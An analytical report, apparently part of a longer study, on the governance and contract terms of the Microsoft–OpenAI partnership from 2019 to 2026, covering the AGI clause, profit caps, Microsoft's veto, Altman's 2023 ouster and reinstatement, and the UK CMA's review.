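In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. The agreement bound the nonprofit as well as its new for-profit subsidiary.

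Microsoft also had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API on its cloud platform, Azure. Most businesses use the API to send requests from their own software to OpenAI's models. In January 2025, OpenAI gained more freedom to get computing power elsewhere and could train models in other companies' data centres, but Microsoft (2025) announced that the API would stay exclusive to Azure through 2030.

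Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology initially covered one model. For one year, Microsoft had the exclusive right to commercialise it, and OpenAI could not make it open source. In 2019, OpenAI said that building its own product would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

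In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. This may have been the one-year right from 2019, but Gonzalez Rogers doesn't name the model in her order. Other companies could still pay to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could get the model itself and build it into its own products.

This deal led Musk to call OpenAI "essentially captured." Notes from a Microsoft meeting the next month record that executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what the judge took to be OpenAI. The phrase "effectively owning" comes from a fragment of someone's notes, and Microsoft's legal rights at the time fell well short of ownership.

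The one-year ban on open-sourcing is the most direct evidence so far that Microsoft's funding limited what OpenAI could release. OpenAI still disclosed GPT-3's size and training data, so the ban isn't evidence that Microsoft made it secretive about its methods. Some limit on open models seems to have lasted for years, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria." But it had released gpt-oss two months earlier, so either the old contract had allowed some open models or Microsoft had agreed to an exception.

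The companies expanded the licence in 2021 and again in 2023. By January 2025 it covered OpenAI's models and infrastructure, for use in products such as Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. At the trial, GeekWire reported, Nadella said Microsoft wanted these rights because it couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. It was therefore "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and needed access to what OpenAI produced. In a 2022 email he had compared the deal to IBM's early partnership with Microsoft on personal computers. Microsoft, the supplier, ended up more valuable than IBM, and Nadella did not want OpenAI to overtake Microsoft in the same way.

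The two companies also shared revenue, with payments going both ways. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Because the payments were based on revenue rather than profit, OpenAI owed them even in years when it lost money.

### How Microsoft had a veto but no board seat

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. But GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listing "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changing OpenAI's structure, distributing money to partners, merging with another company and dissolving.

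Under the partnership agreement, a Major Decision, such as a merger, needed the approval of investors who had contributed more than half of the total investment. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of that total, so the other investors had contributed about $176 million between them. Microsoft could therefore approve or block a Major Decision on its own, even if every other investor disagreed.

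Wetter's testimony is compatible with this veto because the two concern different decisions. Fortune (2025) notes that investors had no vote on how OpenAI was managed. The nonprofit's board chose the chief executive and had the final say over what the company built and released. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, which they warned 10 to 15 minutes before they told him. Microsoft's veto covered only changes OpenAI wanted to make to the legal and financial structure that held Microsoft's money, and Microsoft could not impose such changes itself.

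Investors often ask for rights like these. Someone who puts $1 billion into a company they don't control will want to stop its managers from merging it on bad terms or paying the cash out to other people. None of the rights listed in the memo gave Microsoft a say over safety tests or model releases.

At OpenAI, though, the structure was one of the safeguards. OpenAI could have halted its training runs without asking its investors in order to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it. But if helping the rival had meant merging with it or closing the for-profit company, Microsoft could have refused, and its executives owed loyalty to Microsoft's shareholders.

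In principle, Microsoft could also have used the veto to protect the nonprofit. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft a restructuring plan that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk," the legal risk that a charity improperly enriches private parties. Microsoft could have blocked such a plan, but it had no duty to and stood to gain from OpenAI becoming a more conventional company.

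The veto gave Microsoft the most bargaining power in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that the approval rights covered this conversion. OpenAI was also short of time, because a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by year-end.

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation would have suited Microsoft, because a claim worth a given number of dollars converts into a larger share of a less valuable company. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft, which fell to 27 percent after new investors came in.

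Microsoft also got longer rights to OpenAI's models and the $250 billion Azure commitment. It gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts, among other concessions, and no public document shows that it made its approval conditional on any particular term. But OpenAI had a deadline and needed Microsoft's consent, so it was in a weak position to refuse. In the same deal, the two companies rewrote the AGI clause, the main contractual limit on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

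### How much the profit caps allowed

Until the conversion, each of Microsoft's investments had its own cap on returns. The $1 billion from 2019 could earn up to $20 billion, the $2 billion from 2021 up to $12 billion, and the $10 billion from 2023 up to $60 billion. In total, Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times what it invested.

The same figure came up at the trial. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, which Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls a target. Because $92 billion is the sum of the three caps, it looks like the most Microsoft could initially have earned rather than an estimate of what it would earn. Nadella confirmed the numbers but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

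The largest cap was also due to grow by 20 percent a year, starting in January 2025. The increases compound, so four of them multiply the cap by 1.2<sup>4</sup>, or 2.07. GeekWire's account of the memo suggests that the whole return could roughly double this way, but in the court order the increase applies only to the 2023 investment. On that reading, the $60 billion cap would have risen to about $124 billion after four increases, and Microsoft's total to about $156 billion. After ten increases, the 2023 cap alone would have been about $370 billion.

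The cap on what Microsoft could claim was weak because it doubled every four years, so the longer OpenAI took to pay, the more Microsoft could claim. Amy Hood had doubted that even the original 2019 cap would constrain Microsoft much, and it didn't cover the Azure revenue she was counting on. By May 2026, The Information reported, Microsoft had generated more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending. Microsoft had to build expensive data centres to earn that money, so much of it wasn't profit.

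An OpenAI representative testified that the for-profit's overall cap was "north of $250 billion," and that the nonprofit received what was left only after investors had reached it.

A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost when the caps disappeared in October 2025. Suppose that under the caps, investors took the first $250 billion and the nonprofit took the rest. If OpenAI eventually paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion, and if it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $750 billion. With the 26 percent stake it received instead, it would get $78 billion in the first case and $260 billion in the second. This leaves out the rising cap, later investors' own caps and any dilution of the stake. Still, the nonprofit seems better off with the change if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse off if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders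 thought an AGI company might be, which is the case the caps were meant for.

### The AGI clause as a safeguard

The original AGI clause limited Microsoft's licence to technology that fell short of AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. If it did, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI on its own.

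The idea was that an investor could fund the research without owning its most powerful result. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns, parting ways with them and going back to working for humanity. The investors in his scenario are upset but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to those terms.

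The AGI clause would have required the board to tell when AGI had arrived, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter is too vague to be much help. It doesn't specify how to measure economically valuable work, or whether a system has to do whole jobs or only the separate tasks within them. Microsoft stood to lose a lot of money if the board declared AGI, so it would have contested the board's interpretation of the definition.

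In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The $100 billion threshold protected investors well. Microsoft's caps came to $92 billion, so most of that sum would have gone to Microsoft. The clause posed little risk to Microsoft as a shareholder, because it took effect only once OpenAI could pay Microsoft in full. Microsoft could still have lost access to later models, which would have hurt Copilot and its other AI products.

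The profit threshold made little sense as a test of whether a technology is too powerful for one company to own. It could miss a model that can design a new virus but never earns money, and a very good advertising business could meet it by earning $100 billion without outperforming humans at most kinds of work.

It is also unclear how the profit threshold related to the board's power to declare AGI. TechRepublic describes them as alternatives, either of which could end Microsoft's access. In the documents that The Information described, meeting the threshold was a requirement, which would mean that the board couldn't declare AGI on scientific grounds alone. The nonprofit's independence depended heavily on which account is right, and only the unpublished contract could settle that.

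Money would have influenced both companies' judgment of whether a model was AGI, regardless of whether the public needed protection. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI too early, because it could then stop sharing its new models with Microsoft and, under later terms, its revenue too. Microsoft had a reason to insist that every model fell short of AGI, however capable it was.

The nonprofit's directors were supposed to serve the public, and on paper they decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. But declaring AGI would have denied future models to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power. In November 2023 the directors used a different power that was clearly theirs and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, most of the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft.

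The clause also didn't protect against dangerous systems built before AGI. A model that matched GPT-6 Astra at hacking and could do nothing else would be extremely dangerous but fall far short of the Charter's definition of AGI, so Microsoft's licence would have covered it. Public safety would then have depended on how carefully both Microsoft and OpenAI handled the model. Other parts of the contract may still have let OpenAI withhold it.

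Declaring AGI also would not have obliged OpenAI to test its systems more thoroughly or release them more slowly. OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to the technology and sold it through another company the next day.

The clause still had some value, even if the board never used it. It was the only term that could take OpenAI's most advanced technology away from its largest investor. Microsoft was building its products on models it might someday lose, which gave OpenAI something to bargain with in 2025.

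### The new terms of October 2025 and April 2026

OpenAI used up much of that bargaining power in the restructuring. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which OpenAI said were much higher than the computing power used to train leading models at the time.

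AGI would still have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the API's exclusivity to Azure. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods and any models intended only for internal use. That access was due to expire in 2030 anyway.

An independent panel of experts now had to verify any declaration of AGI. This was an improvement in one respect, because neither company could decide a question in which it had billions of dollars at stake. But the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, and nobody could make OpenAI do that. The panel therefore protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but did not protect the public if OpenAI declared AGI too late or never.

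In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the exclusive licence, the revenue share and the contractual definition of AGI all remained the same. Two months later, they rewrote the terms of the licence and the revenue share and stopped tying payments to AGI.

The agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total that neither company disclosed. OpenAI didn't mention the AGI clause by name, but Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied.

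| | From 2019 | From 2023 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud** | OpenAI uses only Microsoft | Still exclusive; right of first refusal on new capacity from January 2025 | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure; API exclusive to Azure until AGI | Microsoft is the primary partner and gets products first; OpenAI can sell on any cloud |
| **Licence** | Exclusive right to one model for one year | Broader rights to models and other technology | Exclusive until AGI; access to models through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
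| **Revenue share** | No public figure | Both ways; OpenAI reportedly pays 20 percent | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| **Return on investment** | Up to $20 billion on $1 billion | Up to $60 billion on a further $10 billion, rising 20 percent a year from 2025 | Uncapped stake of about 27 percent | Uncapped stake |
| **Effect of AGI** | Falls outside Microsoft's licence | Microsoft loses later models; reported $100 billion profit test | Exclusivity and revenue share end; Microsoft keeps access to models | None announced |

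For governance, a change in October 2025 mattered more than the end of the AGI clause, which most coverage dates to April 2026. Until October 2025, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's most powerful technology. The change gave Microsoft a licence to any AGI that OpenAI builds before the end of 2032.

There is a good case for the changes the companies made in April. When payments depend on whether AGI has been reached, both companies have a financial reason to distort that scientific judgment. A fixed end date removes that reason and is much easier to enforce than a definition. Because the licence is no longer exclusive, Microsoft also has less power to decide who else can offer OpenAI's models. These terms make OpenAI more independent of Microsoft as a business, though it can no longer keep AGI from Microsoft.

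The cap on payments makes a large difference to OpenAI's finances. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relays the $38 billion figure from a single person who knew about the arrangement. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that the share OpenAI pays remains 20 percent. At that rate, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of shared revenue. Its revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025, so reaching the cap will take a long time unless it keeps growing very quickly. If the cap also counts payments made before April 2026, OpenAI will reach it sooner.

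Without the cap, OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, according to The Information, so the new deal could save it $97 billion. PitchBook, in *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028 and calculates that without the cap OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure bills peak. If that is right, OpenAI's plan to become profitable in time depended on a concession from Microsoft, even as the contract between them was getting looser.

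### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Less than five months after the companies dropped the clause, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified. At the model's launch on September 3, 2026, he told reporters that future observers might see it as the turning point, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

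When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without consequence.

Brockman's remark could have started an expensive dispute, but it would not have triggered any version of the clause by itself, because one executive's opinion isn't a declaration by the company or its board.

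Under the original terms, the nonprofit's board would have had to decide whether it agreed with him. If it did, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had and lost the right to later ones. The companies might have disputed Microsoft's rights to Astra itself, since the licence excluded AGI and the board would have just called Astra AGI.

The $100 billion profit test would have been harder to meet. OpenAI was not yet breaking even, but the reported wording required only that its systems have "the ability to generate" the money. OpenAI could have cited its own forecasts as evidence of this, though Microsoft would surely have disagreed.

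Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have declared AGI and asked the panel to verify it. If the panel had agreed, OpenAI would have stopped sharing new revenue with Microsoft. Based on The Information's projection, this might have saved OpenAI more than $100 billion by the end of 2030. Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights but could have kept using Astra and its successors for another six years.

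The panel might well have declined to call Astra AGI. The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI published many impressive scores at the launch but none from GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval comes closest to the Charter's definition of AGI. The omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly. Even a very high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, because GDPval covers single tasks rather than whole jobs. But a panel would have wanted some evidence of this kind, and OpenAI didn't offer any to the reporters.

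If the clause had still been in force, Brockman would probably have been more careful, and OpenAI would have had to support any formal declaration with evidence. Without it, he could say what he thought without consulting a lawyer, but the public lost the only process that might have tested his claim before independent experts. The Charter still promises to help a rival that gets to AGI first. Keeping that promise would require someone to judge how close the rival was, and nobody outside OpenAI has a formal role in that judgment.

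### What the companies have not published

A lawsuit has produced hundreds of exhibits, but outsiders still know the agreements mostly from summaries, press releases and leaks. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the parties to keep many of the documents under seal. She noted that much of the information was irrelevant to the motions before her, and said she would reconsider if the parties used the same documents at trial.

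The missing information includes several terms that would show how well the safeguards worked:

- The companies referred to a contractual definition of AGI as recently as February 2026 but did not publish it with their announcements.
- OpenAI did not name the members of the expert panel when it announced it, or explain who would choose them.
- OpenAI did not define the "safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models created after AGI, or the capability criteria for releasing open models.
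- In its April 2026 announcement, OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's rights to its research and internal models, so it is unclear whether those rights still expire in 2030.
- Neither the October nor the April announcement mentions whether Microsoft kept any right to approve structural changes.

OpenAI has good reason to keep Microsoft's prices private, because it negotiates with other cloud providers that would like to know them. The same reason might justify keeping the exact revenue share and its cap secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the definition of AGI or the rules for choosing the panel. A competitor could do very little with those, and without them nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the clause actually constrained Microsoft.

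The Foundation's directors presumably have access to the agreements, because the nonprofit was a party to the early ones, so the secrecy may not leave them uninformed. But it makes it harder for people outside the board, including employees, researchers and the public, to judge the directors' oversight. When the companies replaced the AGI clause, for example, outsiders could compare only short descriptions of the old and new terms.

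A stock market listing may eventually make more of the contract public. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a document called an S-1 and normally attach its most important contracts, although it can redact some sensitive details. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to go public. The confidential filing let regulators review OpenAI's disclosures but did not make the Microsoft contract public.

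## Microsoft's influence without a vote

In November 2023 Microsoft had no contractual right to choose OpenAI's directors or its chief executive. Its veto covered changes such as mergers, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman without anyone's approval. The board did so on November 17, saying he had lacked candour. By the night of November 21 OpenAI had announced his return, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

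Musk's lawyers call the episode a coup that Microsoft helped engineer. Microsoft says it was protecting its investment in a crisis it hadn't caused. The episode is the best available test of Microsoft's informal influence, because the board used its strongest formal power, firing the CEO, and then had to reverse the decision.

### The days after the firing

OpenAI's staff began to revolt before Microsoft offered anyone a job. By Friday night, Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had resigned. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign."

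Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea." By that evening, according to messages GeekWire read, Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence," and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Altman answered "kk" after Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that once the papers were filed, the company could put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed."

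Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Either figure is roughly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019.

Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would take any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board, so Microsoft did not need its subsidiary.

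Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Sutskever, who had voted with her, gave a similar reason for changing sides. He feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary," a last desperate attempt, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

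Toner's account makes sense, though she has some reason to emphasise outside pressure, since the other explanation for the defeat is that she and her colleagues handled the firing badly. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and unearned shares, and may have to look for work alone, but Microsoft was offering to hire everyone at once.

McCauley recalled a conversation in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been," according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. They may both be right, since Nadella could have wanted Altman back without demanding it. Microsoft did not need to make a demand, because the directors could see what would happen if they refused to take Altman back.

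Nadella said he made the offer to stop OpenAI's people from joining a competitor or starting a new company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said he wanted to help the board get control of its employees. The first explanation is convincing, but the second is less so because the directors could hardly control people who had an open invitation to leave. The offer did, however, keep the team together while the two sides negotiated.

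### The text messages about new directors

On November 21 Altman was negotiating the terms of his return, including who would sit on the board. He discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and, later, Smith. Most of the names were hidden in the first public copy of the thread, but many are visible in the version introduced at the trial, which GeekWire also reported on.

Microsoft's executives objected to two people because of their ties to competitors. Diane Greene had run Google's cloud business, and Scott gave her a "strong, strong no." Bing Gordon, a video game industry veteran, had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Scott himself had suggested Gordon before Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection.

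There is a reasonable argument for keeping people loyal to Google or Amazon off OpenAI's board, since directors see confidential plans and could misuse them, which would hurt OpenAI as well as Microsoft. But Microsoft's executives didn't apply the same standard to people with ties to Microsoft. Their suggestions included Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Leslie Kilgore, who had sat on LinkedIn's board. A director with such ties would have had a conflict of interest whenever OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft, its largest investor.

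Nadella suggested Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, among others. Desmond-Hellmann joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and serve as a director, but added that he was "not really serious," and Nadella gave the message a thumbs down.

By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Smith called Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, smart "but so mercurial" and too risky, and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement to save the company, though he called it "bullshit," and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. Summers joined the board and resigned in November 2025, after the release of his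 correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Summers's appointment shows that Microsoft's executives couldn't dictate who sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI may not have overruled them, though, because Altman asked whether they could accept Summers and nobody refused in the published messages.

The messages also show a conflict of interest that had little to do with Google or Amazon. The new board was going to investigate why its predecessor had fired Altman, and Altman planned for Taylor to handle it. So Altman and OpenAI's largest investor, which wanted him back, were discussing who should judge his conduct. Smith's warning suggests that he understood this. Taylor and Summers later supervised the law firm's review. That doesn't mean they were biased, but a board concerned about its independence would have kept both Altman and Microsoft out of choosing them.

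Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. "I proposed mostly general business leaders," Nadella said, according to Luciano-Adams. "I didn't think the challenge was safety." He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up."

This is a defensible diagnosis of that week's crisis. The board had not given Nadella a specific reason for the firing, and the law firm later found that concerns about product safety hadn't caused it. But the new directors would also have to decide whether OpenAI's models were safe to release. Two of the people they replaced, Toner and McCauley, had expertise in AI safety and governance, according to Musk's lawyers. Nadella was choosing people who could stabilise a company his own business depended on. An investor in his position was unlikely to put safety expertise first, which is a good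 reason not to ask investors to help select the board of a safety-minded nonprofit.

The gap wasn't permanent. In August 2024 OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who now chairs the board's safety committee.

### Microsoft's defence

Nadella defends Microsoft's advice by saying that people at OpenAI asked for it. He testified that Altman and other insiders started the discussions and that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reports. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered "None," according to The American Bazaar. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company.

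The choice of directors partly supports him. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, and none of them was on the initial board of three. Desmond-Hellmann joined four months later, and no public evidence shows that she owed her seat to Nadella's suggestion. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the person who would "personally vet and approve" the nonprofit's new directors. Toberoff's claim overstates what the messages show. Microsoft's executives expressed preferences, objected to some names and accepted a board that none of them had proposed.

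The old directors also won concessions in return for giving way. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat. Altman had to accept an investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. If Microsoft had simply overpowered the old board, the directors would probably have won fewer concessions.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined internal documents from both companies and largely agreed with Microsoft about its role. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events." The CMA found that Microsoft had minimal direct contact with the directors after the firing, that OpenAI's staff and executives organised the letter, and that Microsoft's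 part in choosing the new board was "not decisive."

The employees also had their own motives, including loyalty to Altman and the share sale that the crisis threatened. They would have wanted a quick return to normal even if Microsoft had stayed silent.

The defence is weakest in its claim that the board could have ignored Microsoft. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman was about to return to running a company that got most of its money and computing power from Microsoft. His question to the executives, "can you guys live with it?", suggests that he thought he needed their agreement in practice. Microsoft's objections may have had more effect than its suggestions. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, although the public messages don't show whether the outgoing directors seriously considered them.

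### What might have happened without the offer

The CMA concluded that OpenAI might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support. The evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that he would have stayed out without it.

Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday, two days before Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman. He and Brockman could have started a company, and other AI developers would have competed for the staff. Nadella worried specifically about Google and Musk's xAI.

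But none of these alternatives was as good as Microsoft's offer. A new company would have needed investors, thousands of scarce chips and time to train its own models. Employees who joined Google would have left their work behind. Microsoft already had the computing power and a broad licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation," and that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked him about another line from an interview with Swisher, that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them." Nadella said he had been talking about the technology and wanted to reassure customers that it wouldn't vanish.

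He may well have been speaking to customers, but OpenAI's directors could conclude from the same facts that if they held out, Microsoft might soon have most of OpenAI's staff as well as the right to use its models. The nonprofit would then control a company with few people left to run it. Microsoft had negotiated the licence to protect itself against losing OpenAI, but the licence also made a mass departure easier.

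Without Microsoft's offer, the standoff would probably have lasted longer. Some employees might have hesitated to resign without a job that matched their pay and equity. The directors would have had more time to explain themselves, find a permanent chief executive and talk to investors, though they had used the time they had poorly. Altman might still have returned, because so many employees wanted him back, but he would have had less leverage over the terms.

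Microsoft could have strengthened the directors' position instead, by promising to keep supplying OpenAI under any chief executive and declining to hire its staff. That would have been a large risk, because if the employees had gone to Google anyway, Microsoft would have lost much of the value of its investment to a competitor. The offer weakened OpenAI's board, but Nadella could have made it without any hostility to OpenAI's mission, since he owed his loyalty to Microsoft's shareholders and the offer was sensible from their point of view.

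The directors could have reduced the danger by preparing for it. They didn't consult Microsoft, so they couldn't learn beforehand whether it would support their decision. Nadella said that, as OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, he should have heard from a director first. A call to Microsoft might have tipped Altman off. Still, a board that depends on a supplier needs some idea of what the supplier will do before making a decision the supplier is likely to oppose.

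### The observer seat and other channels

The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a voting director to the nonprofit's board, according to a footnote in the CMA's decision. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements didn't include it.

Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft had not appointed him to OpenAI's board, but he owed duties to Microsoft's shareholders while overseeing a nonprofit that was negotiating with the company.

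After Altman's return, Microsoft wanted more warning of what OpenAI's board was doing. In December 2023 it obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer, who could follow the board's discussions. Even without a vote, an observer can affect a meeting, because directors may speak less freely about a partner when its representative is listening. OpenAI's directors would have found it particularly awkward to discuss whether the company relied too much on Microsoft.

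Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Reuters reported at the time that it did so to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and the CMA later counted the loss of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. But the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites a company spokesperson as saying that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, partly through regular meetings with stakeholders.

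Microsoft also had people inside OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that the companies' agreements let Microsoft place 20 full-time employees there, and Piedmont Exedra reports that it would later be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. One company in the FTC study described embedded staff as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Engineers who work together every day can learn about delays, problems and new models long before these come up at a board meeting.

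This meant that Microsoft could sometimes know more about OpenAI than the directors who were supposed to oversee it, but gave Microsoft no authority to make decisions there.

### Material influence in British merger law

The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023, partly because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had gained enough control for the arrangement to count as a merger, which the regulator could then investigate for harm to competition.

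British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence," the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a legal majority. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. According to *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, a merger can occur when a company acquires any of these or moves up from one to another.

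Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, which helped its case. The CMA hadn't investigated the 2019 deal, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI wasn't selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI mattered commercially, the deadline for reviewing that deal had passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control.

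OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. But in September 2024, when it needed Microsoft's cooperation for a restructuring, it told the CMA that Microsoft had some form of power over five critical inputs, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. The public version of the decision omits most of the details. OpenAI had an interest in complaining by then, since pressure from a regulator might have improved its position in the negotiations, but the CMA also found evidence in the companies' internal documents.

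Those documents showed Microsoft using its position as OpenAI's largest funder "to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy." Microsoft's control over computing power gave it another means of pressure and affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, but the published text doesn't establish whether Microsoft blocked it.

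OpenAI also showed signs of independence from Microsoft. It launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers, made a deal with Apple and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, mostly from other investors. The looser cloud terms of January 2025 let it pursue Stargate, a data centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

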